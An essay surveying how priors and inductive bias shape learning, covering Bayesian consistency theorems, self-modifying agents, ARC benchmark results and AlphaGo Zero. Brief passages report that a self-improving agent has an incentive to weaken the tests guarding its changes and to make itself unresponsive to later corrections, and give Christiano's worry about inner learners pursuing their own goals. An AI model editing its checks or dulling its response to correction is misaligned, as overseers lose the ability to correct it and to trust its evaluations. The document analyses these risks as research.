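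They also propose a new oracle, which answers questions about the predictions of a universal mixture over programs that can consult the oracle. Unlike reflective oracles, it doesn't have to assign an arbitrary output to programs that never produce one. However, all the agents must share one prior, and each can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

These constructions solve the problem for ideal agents. A real machine can only approximate the oracle, and it can't tell in general how close its approximation is. It is still smaller than its world, so it needs hypotheses that leave something out.

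### Landgrebe and Smith: is general machine intelligence impossible?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think that incomplete models rule out AGI altogether. Their argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) has roughly four steps:

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social environment. Such systems keep changing, depend on context and are non-ergodic.
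3. Machine learning generalises reliably only if the data it meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data, and a non-ergodic system doesn't provide this.
4. Nobody can therefore obtain the models that AGI would require.

A process is ergodic if the average over time in one run equals the average over all possible runs. Landgrebe and Smith give an example of a non-ergodic process, a bet that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% per round, so $1 grows to an average of about $131 after 100 rounds. But a typical player loses about 5% per round and ends up with about half a cent.

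This process is non-ergodic, yet a child could learn its rule from a few dozen rounds. Landgrebe and Smith say the example does not generalise to real complex systems, but if so, something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to learn. Step 3 describes one kind of guarantee, but the regret bounds for expert advice hold for any sequence. Meulemans and colleagues also point out that Bayesian prediction needs neither ergodicity nor a stable environment if the truth is in the hypothesis class. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that the truth won't be in the class. That is a good objection to a claim of perfect prediction, but AGI doesn't require perfect prediction.

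One of the three objections they discuss is based on the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs. They correctly reply that the theorem doesn't show whether training will find the right network, and that it assumes a fixed function.

The second objection is that the brain is a physical system, so a computer could in principle simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith call the underlying principle a conjecture, and add that nobody could measure the state of the roughly 10^26 particles involved. They also say that a perfect simulation would reproduce only one course of events in a non-ergodic system. But a person's life is also a single course of events, and a simulated person who coped with new situations as well as a real one would be intelligent. They concede that such a system could be computed if its equations and starting state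 were known. So they are claiming that people will never obtain a good enough model, and they don't prove that intelligence requires a model of the whole system.

Their own account of people suggests that it doesn't. They write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they hold that the brain is entirely physical. If a brain can do this without a complete model of its surroundings, a machine might too.

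The third objection is based on rising test scores. Landgrebe and Smith cite an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, and evidence that models had seen some of the solutions in training. Prior exposure inflates scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests do not prove AGI impossible, but they predict that machines will fail on material absent from their training data. An original proof of an open problem counts against this prediction, because no training text could have contained it.

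## A reasoner that revises its own prior

People have given up many assumptions that once seemed obvious, such as the idea that the Earth stands still. An agent that starts from human-like assumptions might do the same. If it follows Bayes' rule, enough evidence can move it from a familiar theory to any rival to which it gave some probability at the start. But it has to revise itself to consider a theory to which it gave no probability, or to change how it weighs evidence, and it can judge a revision only by the standards it already holds.

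### Drawing level from 1%

Suppose an agent watches a string of bits. It gives 99% of its prior to familiar theories, which all treat each bit as a coin toss, and 1% to an unfamiliar theory that predicts each bit with 90% confidence. Suppose also that the unfamiliar theory is true, so nine in ten of its predictions are correct.

Each correct prediction multiplies the odds in favour of the unfamiliar theory by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each mistake multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. On a log scale, a correct prediction adds 0.85 bits of evidence and a mistake removes 2.32. The average gain per observation is

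0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53 bits.

The theory starts at odds of 99 to 1 against, a deficit of log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits. It reaches even odds after 12 or 13 observations on average, but eight correct predictions in a row are enough. After 50 observations, 45 of them correct, the odds are about a million to one in its favour.

| Starting weight of the unfamiliar theory | Evidence needed to draw level | Observations, on average |
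|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 12 to 13 |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 bits | 38 |
| 1 in a billion | 29.9 bits | 56 |
| 2^(−1000) | 1,000 bits | about 1,900 |
| 0 | no amount is enough | never |

Even a tiny starting weight holds a theory back only slightly here, because the theories make very different predictions. If the unfamiliar theory were right only 51% of the time, it would need about 23,000 observations to go from 1% to equal weight.

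### When priors wash out

Statisticians say that a prior washes out if agents who started with different priors reach the same conclusions from enough data. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an economics teaching site, simulates two agents who watch the same coin. One first gives heads a probability of 0.11, and the other gives it 0.89. After 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, they give heads on the next toss probabilities of 0.635 and 0.647.

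David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about such agreement in 1962. Let P and Q be the probabilities of two agents, and let d_n be the largest difference, after n observations, between the probabilities they give to any event in the whole future. If P gives a positive probability to every event that Q considers possible, then

d_n → 0 with probability 1, according to Q.

Two agents take longer to agree about the whole future than about the next toss. In the simulation, d_n starts at 0.99 and is still 0.23 after 600 tosses. They will never agree if one is certain that the coin is fair and the other is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time, because d_n then stays at 1.

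*Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) presents results of this kind as an answer to the objection that scientific conclusions are arbitrary if they depend on personal priors. This answer is partial, because two agents that both give the true theory a weight of zero may come to agree on the same mistake.

In 1949, Joseph Doob proved a theorem about when an agent's beliefs converge on the truth. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the exact conditions. The theorem assumes that an unknown quantity θ, such as a coin's chance of heads, determines the probabilities of the data, that different values of θ imply different probabilities, and that the observations are independent. The probability the agent assigns to any neighbourhood of the true value of θ then approaches 1 as observations accumulate, for every true value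 outside some set with prior probability zero.

The exception can be large. An agent that is certain the coin is fair satisfies the theorem, because the other values together have prior probability zero. Miller replies that the problem is badly chosen priors. If θ consists of finitely many numbers and the prior spreads its weight smoothly over all their values, the exceptions are negligible. He concedes that the theorem can't guarantee success for any particular value of θ, and that the exceptions can be very large when θ has infinitely many parts.

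### Open-minded and still wrong

An agent learns the true chances of a coin or a die if its prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of them. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain that this condition is not enough for a die with infinitely many faces. In 1963 Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, but an agent with it becomes more and more certain of a different distribution.

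This is possible because a hypothesis can be close to the truth about common outcomes while giving a rare outcome far too little probability. When the rare outcome occurs, the hypothesis loses nearly all its weight. If every hypothesis near the truth has such a flaw, the data may eliminate them all and leave a worse one with the most weight. Most combinations of a prior and a true distribution fail in this setting, in a topological sense of "most".

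According to Diaconis and Freedman, Bayesians tended to answer that nobody would ever use a prior like Freedman's, so the two statisticians examined priors that practising Bayesians had suggested. One example amounts to measuring a length many times, knowing only that the errors are distributed symmetrically. For a certain error distribution with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate settles at a fixed distance above or below the true length, with about equal probability. The ordinary average of the measurements settles at the true length.

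Some priors do work for every distribution on the infinite die. One such prior generates a distribution by breaking up a stick of length 1. A random piece gives the probability of face 1, a random part of what remains gives the probability of face 2, and so on. An agent can choose its opinions about any finite number of faces almost freely and use the stick for the rest. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) therefore concludes from the failures only that the prior has to meet a further condition. Lorraine Schwartz had found a suitable condition in 1965. The prior must put positive weight on hypotheses whose expected log loss is almost as low as that of the truth. Hypotheses that a single rare outcome would discredit don't count toward this weight.

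In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" means pride), the philosopher Gordon Belot (2013) objects to the confidence that Bayesians must have in their own success. He considers an agent that sees a sequence one bit at a time and must judge whether it repeats the same block forever. Suppose the agent is open-minded, so that whatever it has seen, further bits could still change its mind. We can then show it bits that persuade it that the sequence repeats, then bits that persuade it otherwise, and so on forever, so that it never settles on an answer. Such sequences are again typical in the topological sense, but the agent must assign them a total probability of zero.

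As Belot says, other methods also fail on this problem, but people who use them can admit that they may fail. *Pride and Probability* argues in response that convergence to the truth is typical for several natural classes of problems, though every sufficiently complex class has exceptions. *Bayesian Humility* (2016) suggests giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an endless list of exclusive outcomes is the sum of their separate probabilities, so that an agent can doubt its own success. But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) shows that the modest priors proposed for this can converge to certainty about something false. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins also fails for some agents who violate countable additivity (*Merging and testing opinions*, 2014).

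Belot's agent fails at a question about the infinite future that no finite amount of data can settle. Freedman's example is more worrying for a superintelligence, because the agent becomes sure of the wrong distribution although another prior would have led it to the right one. An agent that knew these theorems might want to replace its prior.

### Judging a standard by itself

To replace its prior, an agent needs a way to tell which priors are better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, discusses this problem in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). He begins with an urn from which someone has drawn three red balls and six white ones. If every proportion of red balls was equally likely at the start, the next ball is red with probability 4/11. If the urn started with ten balls of each colour and the drawn balls are not put back, the probability is 7/11, because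 seven of the eleven remaining balls are red. The same draws therefore make red less likely under the first prior and more likely under the second.

An agent could think about sunrises in the second way, as if each one used up a limited supply. Yudkowsky imagines beings who believe that the more often anything has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they keep using priors that never work, they answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!" They see a long record of failure as a reason to expect success.

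Bayes' rule can correct a milder form of this belief. Suppose an agent thinks that each day someone draws a slip of paper from a barrel that began with 10,000 slips marked "sunrise" and 10,000 marked "no sunrise". It gives this theory a prior probability of 99%, and gives 1% to the theory that the sun always rises. The barrel theory gives each sunrise a probability of one half or slightly less, so each sunrise adds about one bit of evidence for the second theory, which becomes the more probable one after seven days. Yudkowsky's beings can't correct their belief this way because they use their rule to judge the rule itself.

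People also judge their own ways of thinking by those ways of thinking. The argument that nobody can escape their starting assumptions builds on this:

1. An agent changes a standard only if it judges the change to be an improvement.
2. It makes this judgement by the standards it holds at the time.
3. Each new standard therefore owes its acceptance to earlier ones, and ultimately to the ones the agent started with.

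Yudkowsky accepts these steps but doesn't think they protect any assumption from criticism. He recommends that people use the best reasoning they have at the time to question everything, including their own brains and Occam's razor. If a principle fails, they should change it and then examine everything again with the improved principles. He gives the example of people who leave a religion. While they still believe, they notice that nobody answers their prayers, or that the creation story makes no sense on its own terms, without first having to empty their minds of the religion.

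The history of science supports him. Scientists once assumed that species never change, that continents never move and that time passes at the same rate for everyone. They gave up all three assumptions because they also held that theories should match observations. They have changed their standards of evidence too. Doctors used to judge treatments by their own impressions, but they now prefer randomised trials, partly because trials showed that some treatments had only seemed to work.

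An agent's later standards depend on its first ones but need not resemble them. An agent can revise an assumption if something else it believes can count against that assumption. It may be unable to do so if it gives no alternative a positive weight, if the assumption keeps the agent from testing it, as AIXI's dogmatic prior does, or if the assumption also determines how the agent interprets its failures.

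Two agents with different starting points might end up satisfied with different standards. Yudkowsky concedes that most randomly generated minds would probably be wrong even after they had made their beliefs coherent. Like Quine, he trusts human minds more because natural selection shaped them. This argument can't persuade someone who doubts induction, and it doesn't directly apply to a machine, whose starting standards come from its designers and its training.

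### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, which revises itself strictly by its current standards. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, environment and goal, and with a program that searches for proofs. It may rewrite any part of its code, including the proof search, but only after it has proved from the axioms that the rewrite will serve its goal better than leaving the code alone and searching further.

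Any rewrite it makes is therefore an improvement if the axioms are true. Suppose one axiom states that the bits it observes are fair coin tosses. A program that looks for patterns in them would then waste time, so the machine could not prove that it should install one, even if the bits alternated for a million steps. If the axioms instead gave the unfamiliar theory from the first example a 1% probability, a dozen or so observations could make the proof possible. The machine also misses real improvements that it cannot prove from its axioms, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem suggests that some exist.

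Newer systems no longer require proof that a change to their own code is useful. They try changes and keep those that raise their scores on a set of tests. This lets them make changes that nobody could prove useful, but which changes they keep now depends on the tests, which provide only limited evidence.

### What self-modification does to learning

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study what happens to an agent's ability to learn when it keeps making changes that look like improvements, in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. In one example, a learner separates points on a line into two groups by the sign of a polynomial, and it can raise the polynomial's degree whenever this increases its own measure of success.

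Suppose a coin toss decides which of two groups each of ten points belongs to. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit any grouping of ten points. A learner that starts with a constant and raises the degree one step at a time will fit the data perfectly after at most nine upgrades, but it will have learned nothing about which group an eleventh point belongs to. Similarly, an AI system that edits its own program until it passes a fixed set of tests can wrongly conclude that it has learned something that applies beyond those tests.

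Wang and colleagues consider all the hypotheses that the learner could ever reach by changing itself. They prove that the learner can guarantee success after a known number of independent examples, whatever their source, if and only if this set of hypotheses has a finite VC dimension. If the VC dimension is infinite, changing the training method doesn't help.

They propose that a self-modifying learner accept a change only if it passes two tests:

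- The error on separate validation data has to fall by more than a set margin, which allows for chance.
- The new hypotheses have to stay within a family that somebody fixed in advance and whose VC dimension has a known limit.

With high probability, each accepted change then reduces the true error by at least some amount τ, so the changes must eventually stop. If the true error starts at 30%, the best hypothesis in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the learner can make at most 20 changes.

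The second test is a permanent inductive bias, because a learner that always passes it stays within the family. Wang and colleagues loosen this limit gradually by allowing a larger family as the amount of data grows. A learner with no limit loses the guarantee but may still learn eventually, as Hanneke's and Blanchard's learners do.

The agent might also edit the tests. An agent optimizing for higher scores has an incentive to weaken whatever blocks its changes, so the tests need protection, and so does whatever protects them. Wang and colleagues say they have not fully solved this problem. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that it matters for safety because people correct AI systems through feedback, which works only while a system can still learn from it. An agent could change itself so that it performs just as well today but hardly responds to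 later corrections. In Bayesian terms, it would have moved some weights close to zero.

### Learning a prior from earlier tasks

An agent can also learn a better prior from tasks it has already solved. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, calculate how much this can help when the agent can check its answers, as with a mathematical proof or a program that has to pass tests. Even without learning, such an agent could find a solution by trying every possibility, so the benefit of learning is speed.

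In the 1970s and 1980s, Levin and Solomonoff described a universal solver that tries all programs and gives more time to shorter ones. If the best program for a task is ℓ bits long, the solver takes at most about 2^ℓ times as long as that program. For a program of 100 bits, this factor is about 10^30. Experience can reduce the factor by shortening the program's description. A mathematician who often uses the same series of steps gives it a name, such as "the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality", and can then try it as a single step.

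Let h be the solution and D the data from past tasks. Achille and Soatto show that the greatest possible speed-up satisfies

log₂(speed-up) = K(h) − K(h | D),

where K(h | D) is the length of the shortest program that produces h when it can also read D. If past tasks reduce the description from 100 bits to 40, the search becomes 2^60 times faster, or about a billion billion times.

The tasks' shared structure limits this gain. If one process q produces both the old tasks and the new one, the old tasks can help only by revealing something about q, so the logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed K(q), the Kolmogorov complexity of q. For a process with a 20-bit description, the speed-up is at most about a million, however many tasks the agent has solved. If the tasks come from Solomonoff's universal prior, there is almost nothing to learn, because that prior has a very short description and its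 samples have little else in common.

Human text seems to be much richer. The information that a long text shares with an equally long continuation grows roughly as the 0.8th power of the text's length, an empirical regularity called Hilberg's law. A text ten times as long therefore shares about six times as much information with its continuation. Achille and Soatto explain this by modeling a world with infinitely many fixed facts, most of which rarely come up. An agent in such a world can keep improving its prior as long as it keeps encountering new facts.

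Their formulas assume that new tasks come from the same source as the old ones, which they acknowledge is not true in practice. An agent that learned its prior from human problems may therefore get little help from that prior on a very different problem. The universal solver gives every program some weight, so a bad prior never rules out a solution completely, but it can make the search too long to be practical, such as 10^30 steps.

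### Why the prior matters for safety

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that the choice of prior is also a safety problem. He thought that the inductive bias of neural networks was much worse than a human prior because it doesn't include knowledge such as logic and causal reasoning. Training therefore rewards a network for developing a better prior internally and using that instead. In effect, the network may develop a second learner inside it that pursues its own goals. This learner could do well in training and then generalise in ways its developers never intended, perhaps with catastrophic results.

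Christiano proposed giving the machine a prior that people can read. A text Z describes background facts, rules of logic and ways to extrapolate trends. People judge how plausible Z is, and they predict individual cases on the assumption that Z is true. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, and the machine then looks for the text with the highest value of

log P(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

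where the sum runs over all the cases in the data, and y is the correct answer to the question x. This is Bayes' rule with human judgements as its inputs. It approximates what people would conclude if they could read millions of cases, and the machine uses the best text to predict new ones.

For texts too long for one person to judge, he suggested having AI systems help with the evaluation, for example by debating each other. Even if all of this works, the machine still starts by ruling out whatever people consider impossible. If people give the true background theory a probability of zero, the first term is minus infinity, and no amount of data can make up for it.

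## Video games and ARC puzzles that test human assumptions

People bring assumptions to every new task. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much some of these assumptions help players by making a video game and removing the cues that players rely on. A year later, the AI researcher François Chollet published the ARC puzzles, which are meant to be solvable with a short list of basic assumptions and no other knowledge. The best AI systems now solve nearly all of these puzzles, and researchers disagree about what that proves.

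### A game without familiar cues

In the game, a small figure has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and an angry pink creature, fetch a key, and then reach a door. The players knew only that they should finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys. For each version, 120 people recruited online played for up to 30 minutes. The layout and the shortest route were the same in every version.

| Version | Average time in minutes | Average deaths |
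|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures have misleading meanings | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
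| All of these visual cues are missing | 20 | 40 |

In two other versions, things fell sideways or the arrow keys worked in reverse. Each took people about three minutes.

The version with misleading pictures showed coins and ice cream where the dangers were, and fire in place of the ladders. Players took longer to finish it than the version with plain blocks, so a wrong assumption did more harm than a missing one. General assumptions also mattered more than particular facts. Players took two and a half minutes longer when they couldn't use their knowledge that keys open doors and spikes kill, but nearly six minutes longer when they couldn't see which places held objects at all.

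When all the visual cues were missing, people moved almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep others playing. Gravity and the arrow keys still worked normally in this version. The researchers also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, which they themselves found extremely hard to finish, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

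### The algorithm that hardly noticed

Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning algorithm that explores out of "curiosity", meaning it gets extra reward for reaching situations it predicts badly. The full game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 when new textures hid what the objects were. The algorithm needed about 4 million actions with or without the new textures.

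Hiding the objects, their meanings or their uses made no significant difference to the algorithm's performance, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to its convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every part of an image and so treats similar patterns alike. Its designers had therefore built in an assumption that human players also make.

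The algorithm lost little when the cues disappeared because it relied on few assumptions, so this result doesn't show that it was a more general learner than the people. People were still about 600 times more efficient when the new textures hid the meanings. We can't tell from this experiment whether they would keep that lead with every cue removed, since the algorithm never played the full game.

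A strong assumption can also stop people from exploring. In another small game, a robot stood near a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around them. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Core knowledge

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others have studied which assumptions people are born with. Their theory of core knowledge, as Chollet (2019) describes it in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, has four parts:

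- **Objects.** Things move as connected wholes, don't suddenly appear or vanish, and affect each other only by contact.
- **Agents.** Some things have goals and pursue them efficiently. If one dot follows another around a screen, we may see a chase.
- **Number.** Small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted.
- **Space.** Things have distances and directions, and can be inside or outside one another.

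Chollet thinks other primates share most of this knowledge. Evolution adds information to genes slowly, so genes could encode only facts that stayed true for a very long time. He concedes that psychologists haven't settled exactly what this knowledge includes.

### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A system scores higher if it becomes more skilled at tasks that differ more from those it has seen before, and lower if it needs more prior knowledge or experience to do so. If two players start with the same knowledge and become equally good at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

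A test of skill alone can't show how well a machine learns, because developers can raise its skill by building in the answers or supplying unlimited training data. Chollet therefore proposes that a test should list the prior knowledge it assumes and require no other knowledge. His own test, ARC, assumes the four kinds of core knowledge and uses no words, arrows or pictures of cats. A machine with less prior knowledge is at a disadvantage, and he says that one with more should not be measured by such a test.

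This makes the test human-centred, which Chollet defends. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all agents and argues, partly from the no-free-lunch theorems, that human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. They can solve packing puzzles in two dimensions, do less well in three, and effectively can't solve them in four. But Chollet sees no reason why machines couldn't learn more efficiently than people or over a wider range of tasks.

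*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. The doubt is reasonable but matters little here, because the question is how well a system can learn.

### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Each puzzle in the first two versions of ARC shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The third version consists of small games played on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal as well as the rules.

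| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Typical human time | 30 seconds per puzzle | 5 minutes per puzzle | a few minutes per game, up to about 20 |
| An early best score | about 20% (2020 contest) | 24% (2025 contest) | 0.5% (best model at release) |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The early scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the latest from ARC Prize's results page. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also score above 93% on all three.

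The winner of the 2020 ARC contest searched through combinations of operations that people had written by hand. In 2024 the best contest entries trained a network further on each puzzle's examples before answering it, and reached 53.5% on the first version of ARC. Around the same time, OpenAI's o1 and o3 models made progress by reasoning at length before they answered.

On ARC-AGI-3, a system's score depends on how many actions it needs. For a level that takes the human baseline h actions and the system a actions, the score is

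(h / a)²,

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. The baseline is roughly the middle performer among those who finished the level, so it is higher than the average person's performance.

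GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand and used them to track the state and plan ahead. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a human brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. The model's price covers far more than electricity, but people are still much cheaper.

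That run scored 99.9%, while the same model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness. A harness is the software around a model, which determines, among other things, what the model can remember. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while OpenAI's preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% an earlier OpenAI model scored on the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in two months. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores on the standard harness of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

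Smaller systems have also improved. In the 2026 contest, where programs run offline on limited hardware, Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Its agents test guesses about a game with short series of actions and keep files of the rules they have confirmed and ruled out. Nobody trained the model on the test games, so whatever it learned about them during play was in its context and those files.

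### Learning, or human assumptions learned earlier?

Training on similar puzzles can replace much of the learning that the test is meant to measure. A developer can have a model invent millions of ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions of ARC, deliberately or not. In one of its tests, it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers without mentioning ARC, yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

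*ARC-AGI-3* was designed to make this harder. The designers deliberately made the private games different from the public ones. They also considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Specialised help also transferred badly in an early trial. A harness that researchers had developed on three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one variant of a game, but left it at 0% on another game.

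OpenAI's harness is less open to this objection, because preserving a model's reasoning gives it no information about the games. I think GPT-6's results therefore show fast learning. The rules of each private game were new to it, and it worked them out in fewer actions than most people. But the rules were about objects, movement and goals, which had appeared many times in its training. The score counts only the actions taken in a game, not the training. By Chollet's 2019 definition, that earlier experience should count against the model, and a system with so much prior knowledge shouldn't be taking the test at all.

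Much less training is enough for a modest score. ARC Prize gave a 2025 award to CompressARC, a network that trains only on the puzzle it has to solve and gets 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, and notes that the public training puzzles contain every concept the evaluation puzzles need. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) confirms that the puzzles were designed this way. A machine can therefore learn a useful part of core knowledge from a small set of examples, whether or not babies are born with it. However, Vakde's network scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

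The foundation doesn't claim that GPT-6 is an AGI. The foundation's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but says the key unknown is how robustly it can model new situations. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that ARC may measure an aptitude for one class of puzzle. The leading models now do well on both the grid puzzles and the games, which partly answers this concern, but people designed both around the same four kinds of knowledge. The next version of ARC, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether machines can come up with new ideas.

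### A test that people would fail

A test with non-human assumptions would still need patterns, because if its answers were random, every learner would do equally badly, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. The patterns would have to be ones that people don't expect, such as those in the four-dimensional puzzles that Chollet mentions. The game with reversed gravity and scrambled keys and the game with hidden rewards are small steps in this direction. Random programs, like those that Grau-Moya and colleagues used to train networks, go further because nobody designed their output to make sense to people.

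ARC could also easily be made alien to people. Suppose we shuffle the 900 cells of a 30-by-30 grid, using the same shuffle for every puzzle. No information is lost, and a learner with no assumptions about space would do exactly as well as before. A person would see only coloured noise, because the cells of each object would be scattered across the grid. Systems that rely on human assumptions about space would presumably fail at first too.

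A learner that saw enough shuffled grids might eventually solve the puzzles. Neighbouring cells in ordinary puzzles often have the same colour, so the learner could work out which cells belong next to each other, put them back in place and solve the puzzles in the usual way. A person with a computer could do the same. Both would first have to suspect that the grid was shuffled, and three examples would be far too few to undo it.

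## AlphaGo Zero: learning Go without human games

The models that score well on ARC had learned from human writing before they saw any puzzles, so we can't tell from their results how far a learner can get without human knowledge. The board game Go allows a cleaner comparison. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. DeepMind first built AlphaGo, which started by imitating human experts, and then AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves.

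### From imitation to self-play

AlphaGo used two neural networks. One learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself, and the other learned to predict which side would win. During a game, the program combined both networks with a search through possible continuations. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

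AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program with a single network, which receives the current position, the seven before it, and the colour to play. It outputs a probability for each move and a number v between −1 and 1 that predicts the result. The program learns in a loop:

1. Start with random network parameters.
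2. In each position, run 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network.
3. Play a move that the simulations favoured, and carry on until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
4. Adjust the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those from the search, and v comes closer to the actual result.
5. Let the new network play 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, use it for the next round of self-play.

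At each point in a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √n / (1 + N).

Here Q is the average value of the positions that this move has led to so far, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have already tried it, n is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The program therefore tries the network's favourite moves early, but it moves on if they turn out badly. With invented numbers, a search might end like this:

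| Move | Network's probability | Simulations that tried it | New target for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 320 | 20% |
| B | 30% | 1,200 | 75% |
| C | 10% | 80 | 5% |

Training moves the network's estimates towards the values in the last column, so the next search starts from better guesses. The estimates are worthless at first, but the recorded winner of each finished game is correct from the start.

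After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. It had overtaken that version after 36 hours, while the older program had trained for months. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games and won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept some features that people had designed.

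Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design purely to imitate human players. It correctly predicted 54.3% of the moves in professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. Yet within its first day of training, the self-taught network beat the one trained on human play. A network trained to imitate experts copies their mistakes along with their good moves.

Silver and Hassabis wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Much of what the program learned was still familiar to human players, including many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, though it later came to prefer some new variants. It was slow to learn ladders, a kind of chase across the board that human beginners pick up almost immediately.

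### What DeepMind still built in

AlphaGo Zero's designers supplied no human games, but they did supply a good deal else:

- The rules, including which moves are legal and who has won.
- A perfect simulator, so that the search always knows which position follows a move.
- The board's symmetry. Rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing important, so the program could turn each position into eight training examples.
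- A convolutional network, whose small, repeated filters suit Go because the rules are the same everywhere and depend on neighbouring points.
- A contest between two players who both see the whole board, with a clear winner.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from using a simulator of the game to search ahead. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, but its network without any search was rated 3,055, below the 3,739 of the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol.

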